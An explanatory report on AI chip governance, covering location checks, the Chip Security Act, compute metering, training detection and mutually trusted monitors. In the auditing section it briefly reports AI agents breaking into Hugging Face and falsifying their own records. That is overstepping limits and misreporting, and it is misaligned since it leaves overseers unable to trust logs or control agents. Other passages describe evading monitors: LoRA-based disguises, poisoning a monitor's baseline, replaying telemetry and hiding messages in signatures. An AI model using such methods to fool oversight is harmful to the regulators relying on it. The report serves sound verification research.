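Other ways of locating a chip are more precise but easier to cheat. Satellite positioning can be accurate to about 3 metres in good conditions, but its signals may not reach inside a data centre, and IAPS says that equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Methods based on nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi routers are accurate to 50 to 500 metres in most cities, but they depend on infrastructure that IAPS considers insecure. IAPS would trust such methods only with owners who are very worried about getting caught, such as a closely regulated international company.

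### Pings compared with inspections

In October 2026 Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares five ways to check where chips are: inspecting them on site, asking the owner to mail them in, inspecting them by video, using inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation covers satellites, network-based methods and pings.

CSET judged location methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also weak on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

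The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated for each one what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would probably detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. This is plausible because a landmark can repeat its check at almost no expense, whereas inspectors have to travel each time. Running so many scenarios keeps the ranking from depending on one guess about, say, the cost of a visit, but all the scenarios rely on the same model. The study also did not compare the two methods in a search for real smuggled chips.

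Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have "serious limitations". They can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is using a chip, Voltgrid News reports. Feldgoise expects location checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but he calls the size of that effect unknowable. CSET concludes that combining pings with a few physical inspections would probably be the most effective approach.

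Inspectors are useful partly because a chip that is still in its box can't respond to a ping. At the December hearing, Huang said customers often leave computers with Nvidia chips boxed up in data centres for weeks or months before installing them. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips, but Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections. Nvidia's chief lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but both Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating.

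Pings would not have shown whether the chips were boxed or smuggled, since they would not have responded in either case. The inspectors could have found out, but only with access to every box. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes the same gap during shipping and warehousing, and proposes using video and on-site inspections alongside pings.

A chip can also stay where it is supposed to be while someone in China uses it over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might run services for an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would return the same result in both cases, so someone would have to check which customers rent the chip.

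The US government has begun to address this by requiring data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule of 16 November, described in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is meant to stop companies based in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips abroad. It also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a higher than normal risk of diversion.

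### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's central provisions. Rehman has no legal training, but most of the paper's criticisms rest on the quoted text.

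In the March version, the mechanism may be software, firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip), hardware or a physical measure. Options include pings and periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department decides which to require, so the act could take effect without any chip reporting its location. The mechanism must allow reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible on the day the act becomes law.

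The bill's term "periodic" allows unannounced audits but doesn't require them. Rehman objects that an owner with notice could therefore move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The IAEA uses unannounced inspections to guard against this.

The March version also gave the government much more time than the original had:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
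| A security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| A rule on reporting possible diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| An assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms for new exports | Commerce must require suitable ones | Commerce may require them, up to two years after the assessment |

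If the act became law in December 2026 on these terms, exporters might not need any mechanism until December 2027, or a stronger one until December 2030. Commerce could act sooner. Rehman assumes that pressure from the semiconductor industry lengthened these deadlines but offers no direct evidence.

The bill does not require a chip to stop working in the wrong country. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely) or geofencing (making a chip work only in permitted places). Companies could still build in these functions voluntarily. IAPS describes designs in which regulators disable or slow a chip until its owner proves its location, but under the bill a failed check leads only to a report.

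The Center for AI Safety says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they obtained credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The reporting clause that Rehman quotes from the March version goes further, calling for a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, once the company has had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This difference matters because pings can confirm that a chip is nearby but can't prove that it has gone to China. If companies had to wait for credible evidence, they might never report a smuggled chip that stopped responding. Under the March wording, they would have to report it, but they would also have to report a chip that couldn't respond because a broken cable had gone unrepaired for too long.

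In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's protest. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and Congress was expected to release the defence package within days. Faisal says the act requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text accepts inventory software alone, it will allow a method that CSET considers too easy to cheat.

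Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's prospects are good. As of 4 December it was not yet law, and its deadlines and mechanisms could still change from the March version.

### What the industry objects to

Tech Policy Press argues that tracking won't work on a large scale, because chips sit inside devices and servers in complicated, often opaque facilities, and making sense of their locations would take vast infrastructure and international cooperation. This is a strong argument against following every chip in real time. Periodically checking that a chip is outside China requires much less, and several pieces of evidence suggest that it is feasible.

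In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary in favour of the bill, Dorsey (2026) says that engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia apparently told Representative Bill Foster, a backer of the bill, privately that its tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in *MIT Technology Review*. The industry was opposing the bill in public. The evidence is an account of a private exchange, and "doable" leaves open how much the checks would cost and how well they would withstand a determined smuggler.

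Nvidia's own product, Fleet Intelligence, is better evidence. Introduced in 2025, it lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It relies on attestation, a device's cryptographically signed statement about its identity, software or activity. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

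Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, which suggests that location checks are possible at scale. But Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The number of chips covered also doesn't show how many smuggled chips the tool would find, because customers who signed up while it was optional had little reason to hide theirs.

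CSIS objects that the bill could help foreign chipmakers. A buyer who doesn't want an American company or government to know where its chips are might choose a supplier that doesn't check. More buyers would do so if the alternatives could compete with Nvidia's best chips. But IAPS suggests that reliable checks could help American exports, because a government that can verify where chips go has less need to restrict sales to whole countries.

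Other critics fear that a mechanism for locating chips could become a back door for spying or sabotage. Supporters reply that companies would keep the data themselves. This addresses the concern about government surveillance, but buyers must still trust the chip's designer.

### Chips already sold and alerts without investigators

The act would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would do little about chips already smuggled to China. AI Frontiers explains that existing chips could take part in location checks after a firmware update, but a smuggler has no reason to install one. Nvidia says the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence works only on its two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 demonstration suggests that some older chips could support pings in another way, though their keys might be less well protected.

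If BIS had a register of every exported chip's serial number and buyer, and all honest owners installed the update, officials could focus on the chips that never responded to a location check. IAPS favours combining location checks with such a register. The March version of the act would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and Rehman would make this compulsory.

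Even then, a missing reply only gives officials a reason to investigate. Suppose 2 million registered chips abroad are supposed to reply once a week, and each week 0.5% fail to for innocent reasons such as repairs, power cuts and network faults. Officials would receive 10,000 false alerts a week. They could reduce that number by, for example, waiting until half of a shipment had been silent for a month, so that most broken machines would no longer trigger an alert. But a shipment of new servers still in their boxes would trigger a false alert, and officials would miss a smuggler who took a few chips from each of many shipments.

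The companies could do some of the sorting, because the March version gives them time to verify or repair a mechanism before they report. Nvidia would then have to question its customers, some of whom spend billions of dollars on its products. Huang told the Senate that smuggled chips come from "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia may have no contract with such a buyer and no right to enter its building.

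The harder cases would go to BIS, which already receives leads from trade records, intelligence agencies, companies' tips and its own visits abroad. Feldgoise says the present system struggles to enforce the controls on AI chips. He thinks the realistic aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings, since no system could stop every diversion. Pings would help if they led investigators to the right warehouse, but BIS would still need the staff to investigate.

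Transformer describes the bureau's resources as constrained. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from April on the bureau's staff shortages and slow licensing. The November rule has since added to the bureau's workload, because companies with pending or ongoing sales to the five newly listed countries have 90 days to obtain licences.

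## Can an AI chip report or limit what it computes?

A ping can show that a chip is in Singapore, but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a model its owner has promised not to build. Some laws and proposed treaties depend on that difference. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and gives its developer extra duties. A US executive order, in force from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that such rules rely on figures developers supply, and that neither the EU nor the United States set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

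Engineers have proposed hardware that would fill this gap. Some would report use, by counting operations or recognising the kind of work a chip is doing. Some would prove a claim about use, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. Some would limit use, by stopping a chip when its licence runs out or by restricting which other chips it can exchange data with. Researchers have built and tested several ways of recognising training, but most of the hardware for counting and limiting operations exists only as designs.

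### Why one chip's count is not enough

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A single chip would need almost 8,000 years. With 100,000 chips the developer finishes in 29 days, and each chip performs 10²¹ operations. The same chips could perform the same number of operations in 29 days of quite different work:

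| What the 100,000 chips do | Count on each chip | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Train one model together | 10²¹ | 10²⁶ |
| Train ten models, in groups of 10,000 chips | 10²¹ | 10²⁵ |
| Answer customers' requests | 10²¹ | None |

A regulator also has to know which chips' results went into the same model, because the meter readings add up to 10²⁶ in every case.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a way to record how much computation goes into a run. It is part of a proposal called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), in which a "guarantee processor" sits beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors the data going in and out. Before a run, the operator switches the chip off and on again to clear its memory, and the guarantee processor sets its count to zero. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip,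 its guarantee processor attaches a log of how many operations each chip contributed to that data. The receiving chip's guarantee processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log covering a million chips would take up about 30 MB, which is little compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

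A developer could try to cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it again later as if it were ordinary data, which would reset the chip's count of operations to zero. Petrie and Aarne propose having an auditor approve incoming data, or delaying unexplained data for months. They calculate that if chips stopped at 10²⁶ operations and every restart meant a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months.

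### Three designs for a meter

Such a log is only as accurate as the count on each chip. Ansari compares three designs for producing that count.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block holds an allowance, subtracts one for every operation it authorises, and stops part of the chip from working when the allowance reaches zero. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip. The blocks limit operations but don't report them, though whoever issues the allowances knows the maximum number of operations a chip could have performed.

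In FlexHEG, the guarantee processor does the counting. Petrie and Aarne don't give its size, but they estimate its workload. Rechecking the calculations of one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell chip would take computing power equal to roughly 1/192 of that chip's. Encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fastest links would take about 3% of the H100's. To count the chip's operations, the guarantee processor could scan the chip's code, estimate from its power use or read the chip's own performance counters, though a count based on those counters would have the same weaknesses they do.

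The cheapest design uses counters that chips already have. The H100 tracks its operations, memory accesses and data traffic, and a manufacturer could add a limit on these totals, set by a licence.

| Design | Claimed cost | Main weak point | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many security blocks | About 0.5% of an H100 for 10,000 blocks | The blocks are physically exposed across the chip, and protection against attacks may need more transistors than Petrie allows | Circuit design, not yet made or tested in April 2026 |
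| Guarantee processor | No area given; about 3% of an H100's computing power to encrypt its fastest links | One component to defeat, and it may slow the chip's traffic | Design, plus a prototype that measures power |
| Adapted counters | Little new circuitry | Firmware can reach the counters, which engineers designed for debugging | Counters exist, but not the secure version |

Ansari would use adapted counters for domestic rules, where chip owners cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. This makes sense because a regulator can fine a domestic company that falsifies its counters but cannot fine another state.

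Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these mechanisms, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. To save time, they suggest adding guarantee processors to existing computers, perhaps by replacing the network card. However, an attacker could then separate the guarantee processor from the chip more easily.

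### Recognising training from outside

Researchers have made more progress in recognising what kind of work a chip is doing. In each training step, the chip computes the model's output, works out how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Answering a customer's request (inference) takes only the first stage. Working out the changes takes about twice as many operations as computing the output, so training produces a distinctive pattern of power and memory use.

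In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for this pattern in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They also tried 20 families of disguise, such as adding idle time or imitating cryptocurrency mining. On disguises it had not seen, the classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average, or 92.2% if they included disguises designed with knowledge of how it worked.

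The most effective disguise cut detection to 43%. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and hid the brief updates among long stretches of inference. Two months earlier, Ansari had noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion, a gap this experiment fills.

The readings pass through software that the chip's operator controls. A cloud company can therefore use them to check its customers, but a government can't rely on them to check the cloud company, because the company could replay readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that some future hardware will protect the readings.

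In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip, so their measurements did not rely on the operator's software. From five seconds of current, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. They then tested four ways to disguise a workload, each on a classifier trained with examples of only the other three. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but detected the fourth, diluted LoRA, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the short dip in power during a weight update raised that rate to at least 98%.

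The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. If the 29-day run in the example lost 69% of its speed, it would take about 94 days, so even an undetected cheat would need much more time or many more chips.

Both classifiers needed examples of training to learn from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used no such examples. He recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU during the work its operator had declared, such as answering requests or sitting idle, and the monitor flagged anything that looked different. In one day of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

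The weakness of this method is that the operator could secretly train a model while inspectors make the reference recording, which would make the monitor accept training as normal. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, and the monitor then missed every part of one hidden training run. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so inspectors would not have noticed the problem. Testing the monitor with undisguised training would not have revealed it either, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of such training.

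One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. That rate comes from a single alarm, which is too little evidence to establish it, and inspectors could wait until many chips raised alarms together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip, as did Kimpson, whose model had only 168 million weights. Recognising training also doesn't reveal the model's size, so inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ operations would still have to connect the chips to one another.

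### Proving what a chip computed

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses attestation to confirm a chip's identity and location, but attestation can also show what software the chip runs. At start-up, the chip checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, and can then sign a statement identifying its software. The computation runs inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading or changing its contents.

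In 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on extending this to a whole training run. Petrie and Aarne explain that, in EQTY's approach, the chips' keys sign a record of the initial software, and another key then signs any data or code loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. But the developer could still train a different model without the signing software, and the signatures would not reveal it. In April 2025, Nvidia's version of the technology also covered only one server at a time.

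FlexHEG would deal with unrecorded work through "compute accounting". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes guarantee processors that issue a signed receipt for each piece of work and can combine many receipts into one statement, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations. The developer can keep the detailed receipts private. To prove that it has not trained a larger model, it shows that its receipts, including those for idle time, account for all the computing its chips could have done.

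This closely resembles nuclear material accounting, and it would have the same problem with large facilities, as seen at Rokkasho. The 100,000 chips in the example can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the receipts were uncertain by 1%, 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations could go unexplained, enough to hide a training run above the EU's threshold.

Proof of training checks the calculations themselves. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used. A checker picks two consecutive snapshots, repeats the training between them and compares the results. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which firmware on the chip also records a hash of each snapshot. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different one, so the developer can't alter the snapshots afterwards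 without being detected. To repeat the training, the checker needs the weights, which the developer may not want to hand over. Shavit suggests doing the check on a neutral set of computers that both sides trust. According to Ansari, nobody has yet proved that such protocols are secure.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they can pick some at random and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which checks that they match and that the declared work really produces those results. If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 of them finds at least one false record about 96% of the time:

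1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

This holds however many records there are, which makes the method attractive for a huge data centre. But if a developer has to falsify only one record in a million, the same 3,200 checks will find it 0.3% of the time. The system is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, and would not directly detect the work. It is still a specification, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

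A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a calculation meets a stated condition. Others can check it without seeing the inputs, so it could in theory remove the need to show anyone the data. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and recommends new hardware instead. Such proofs are getting faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a working prototype that generates a proof about the outcome of training in 41 to 59 seconds and checks it in under half a second. Earlier systems took longer to prove a single step for a much smaller model. The prototype ran on synthetic numbers with the dimensions of real models, so the test measured how long a proof takes but did not verify an actual training run.

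### Licences that expire and chips that can't connect

A government can't reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip, because the owner can disconnect it from the internet. Petrie's security blocks therefore stop unless they receive permission to continue. A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. The number is new each time, so an old licence won't work again. Switching the chip off resets the allowance to zero. Each block also does a small but necessary job, such as directing data, so an attacker would have to get around most of the thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits that depend on them.

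Licences could also use existing security hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares licences to temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or slows. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells a product that unlocks extra processor features, so the basic idea is commercially viable. However, an AI chip's licence would have to withstand much more determined attackers.

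*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such licences as a "pause button", with a national regulator or treaty body setting each chip's budget of operations. In the example, a budget of 10²⁰ operations would last a chip 2.9 days, so the developer would need ten licences for each of its 100,000 chips to complete the run. The authority could halt the run by refusing to renew the licences. But a company using its chips to answer customers would send the same renewal requests at the same rate. Without other evidence of what the chips were doing, the authority would have to let both companies continue or stop both.

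Limits on connections address this problem more directly, because training a large model requires chips to exchange results constantly. One proposal would let chips communicate quickly only within an authorised group and limit connections outside the group to less than 1 GB a second. An H100 can exchange up to 900 GB a second with nearby chips. A group of 1,000 chips would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. FlexHEG could enforce the grouping by encrypting data, with each guarantee processor giving the key for its data only to approved chips.

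Newer training methods weaken this limit because they need much less communication. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, and a training run whose computers synchronised only every 38 minutes. At two bytes per weight, 10 billion weights take up 20 GB. A connection of 1 GB a second can carry that in 20 seconds, so the limit would barely slow a run that synchronised every 38 minutes. A model 100 times larger would need 33 minutes for each exchange, nearly the whole interval, unless its developer compressed the data. Ansari found no study of what speed would prevent the largest training runs while still allowing ordinary scientific computing, and rates on-chip connection limits as speculative.

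### What is ready, and what it would leave out

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Those deployable now include cloud companies' billing records, site electricity metering, physical inspections and export controls. Software for checking chips' locations is near-term. On-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches need research and development, and a system requiring several governments to approve a training run cryptographically is speculative.

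Ansari then asked which mechanisms suit domestic rules, agreements between two states, a treaty with many members, or voluntary commitments by companies. He concluded that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. This is broadly true of the six he names as the core of treaty verification. Four still need research and development, but at least parts of the other two, physical inspections and controls on the chip-making supply chain, could be used today. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, made without a panel of experts, and they predate the experiments on disguised training.

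A companion taxonomy, *Beyond Training* (2026), rates another 20 mechanisms for monitoring models in use and reports a similar pattern. Commercial platforms already have many of the necessary tools, but these cover less when an operator is hostile or runs the model on its own computers.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask what would remain unchecked if the mechanisms worked. They divide enforcement into keeping known data centres within the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention goes to known data centres. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and four include on-chip verification mechanisms.

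Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic than Ansari about known data centres, mainly because they allow for a much cruder remedy. If inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, they can have the power cut and confirm that it stays off. This needs no new chip design, but it also stops all the permitted work. Better meters and proofs are valuable because they could let that work continue, which would make states more willing to join an agreement.

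They expect enforcement to fail first in the search for hidden chips, which becomes harder as dangerous models need less computing. Epoch AI has located data centres that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed in the example, a site with 10,000 chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days.

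## How can both sides trust a built-in monitor?

A current probe on a chip's power cable can detect training, but in a real inspection the probe would sit in a building that the operator controls. The inspectors would need to know that its readings are genuine and that nobody has moved it or fed it a recording. The operator would need to know that it measures only what both sides agreed to, because the same device could collect trade secrets or hide a switch for turning the chips off.

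In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the two sides the Verifier and the Prover. They write that the openness that would demonstrate a state's compliance may also make the state less secure, and they consider this trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Inspectors might feel safest with a sealed box that sends them encrypted data, but the inspected state might not be able to tell such a box from a spying device.

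### Signed data and sealed boxes

Nuclear inspectors avoid part of this problem by separating authenticity from secrecy. A sensor can use a secret key to sign each reading, together with the time and a serial number, much as a chip signs its answer to a ping. If the operator changes a reading, the signature no longer matches. Deleting a reading leaves a gap in the serial numbers, and a replayed reading has the wrong time.

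A signature leaves the data readable, so the operator can read every message before it leaves. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on this arrangement during the Cold War. It was meant for sensors that would be placed in the other side's territory to check a ban on nuclear tests. The host country would want to be sure that a foreign sensor was sending only earthquake data.

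In 1983 Simmons described how whoever builds the sensor can still hide messages in its signatures. Some signature methods use a random number, so one reading can have many valid signatures, and the builder can encode information in which one the sensor sends. A choice among 1,024 signatures carries 10 bits, enough to identify any one of 1,000 missile silos. A method that allows only one valid signature for each reading removes this channel, though a rigged sensor might still signal through the timing of its messages.

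Even a perfect signature shows only which sensor produced a reading. Someone could hold a photograph in front of a camera, or cut the cable between a detector and its electronics and feed in a false signal. Inspectors therefore want readings signed as close to the detector as possible, inside a tamper-indicating enclosure, a case whose surface shows drilling or repair. Engineers can add a circuit that erases the signing key when somebody opens the case, but inspectors still have to visit and examine the case.

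### One instrument for the operator and the inspector

An operator often needs the same readings as the inspectors. Staff at Rokkasho, for instance, need to know how full their tanks are. A second set of instruments costs money and may need more holes through the concrete, so the operator and the IAEA sometimes share one set. Whoever maintains the shared instruments could also tamper with them.

Engineers can reduce that risk by splitting the signal at the instrument, so that a signed copy reaches the inspectors' recorder before the operator's computers can change anything. Inspectors also test shared sensors independently. They can calibrate a gauge with their own reference standards, take a sample for their own laboratory, or compare the gauge with an instrument that only they control.

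The IAEA calls its independent role in verification essential, and comprehensive safeguards agreements require states to cooperate with it. The standard agreement also requires the IAEA to protect any commercial secrets it learns.

Sometimes a monitor's reading is secret. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working out how inspectors could verify plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons were built. They developed equipment with an "information barrier". The equipment takes the measurement inside a closed box and shows only a red or green light to indicate, for example, whether a container holds more than an agreed mass of plutonium. This protects the owner's secrets, but the inspectors have to trust the light, so they need to test the box on known material and examine its parts. The project ended in 2002 without leading to any inspections.

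A power probe could also have an information barrier, and report only "training" or "no training" instead of the current. The operator would reveal less about its models, but the inspectors would lose the recordings they need to recognise a new disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp detected their hardest disguise from a short dip in power, which such a report would not have shown.

### Who monitors whom?

The IAEA doesn't sell reactors and has no commercial stake in what it finds at a plant, and the plant's operator can't dismiss it. Politics can still influence it because states fund it and sit on its board.

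An AI developer, by contrast, usually monitors its own customers, using its own software and keeping its own records. It has good reason to look for people copying its model, but less reason to look for evidence that its filters failed or its staff broke the rules. A log of customers' requests also contains nothing about the developer's own unannounced training runs. A chip exporter is in a similar position when it checks whether its buyers have resold its chips, because it may lose the sale if it finds that they have.

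Anthropic says that its reviewers can't alter the log of which customer records they opened. This is a useful check on individual employees, but customers still have to trust Anthropic about the log. A company could offer stronger assurance by depositing a hash of each day's log with an outside body, which would expose any later edits. It could still omit an embarrassing event before computing the hash, so outsiders would also need a way to test whether the log was complete.

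Independent auditors could do such tests if they had enough access. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026 to promote audits of the leading AI companies. He and his colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that companies already arrange, and the highest would be strong enough for states to rely on in a treaty.

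Harack and colleagues suggest a mutually verified data centre, a set of computers that both sides have checked and that can run tests without revealing private data. One of their principles is to make the infrastructure transparent and keep the test content secret. The developer can then check that the auditor's computers aren't copying its weights, but it can't see the auditor's questions and train the model to pass them. The auditor also needs to know that it received the model customers use. It could compare a hash of the tested weights with one that the developer's servers report through attestation.

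In 2026, auditors' access still depended largely on the developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research could compare transcripts from many agents, far more than an ordinary customer sees. But they started work after the break-in and relied on records from OpenAI's own systems, and the agents had falsified some of those records. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its models, which gives officials a chance to find faults before release. But the government also has its own interests, because it buys the models and can ban them.

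The EU's AI Act gives public authorities a firmer legal basis. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. An evaluator could then examine a model without the developer's invitation, but testing one model is much narrower than continuously monitoring a data centre. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

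### China questions Nvidia about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export restrictions. The US government restricted its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed sales to resume in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors", hidden ways for an outsider to access or control the chip. According to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator also told the company to submit proof, citing Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information.

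Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the Chinese regulator's reasons for summoning Nvidia. US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include "tracking and location" functions, as in the Chip Security Act, introduced that May. The regulator also said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported the stronger claim that such technology was built into the H20. The bill and the mature technology are reasons to ask whether the H20 has a backdoor, but they don't show that it does.

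Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. A spokesperson told the Associated Press (carried by CTV News) that the company's chips have no back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". On 5 August David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a longer reply that also rejected kill switches, including any that a government might require. He argued that hackers and hostile states would find and exploit any hidden control. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project for encrypted telephones that gave officials a way to decrypt calls and turned out to have security flaws. Reber distinguished hidden controls from monitoring or location software that a device's owner knows about and chooses to use.

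Chinese officials nevertheless urged companies that August to avoid the H20, especially for government work. They may have had commercial motives too, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The public evidence doesn't settle how much of the concern was sincere.

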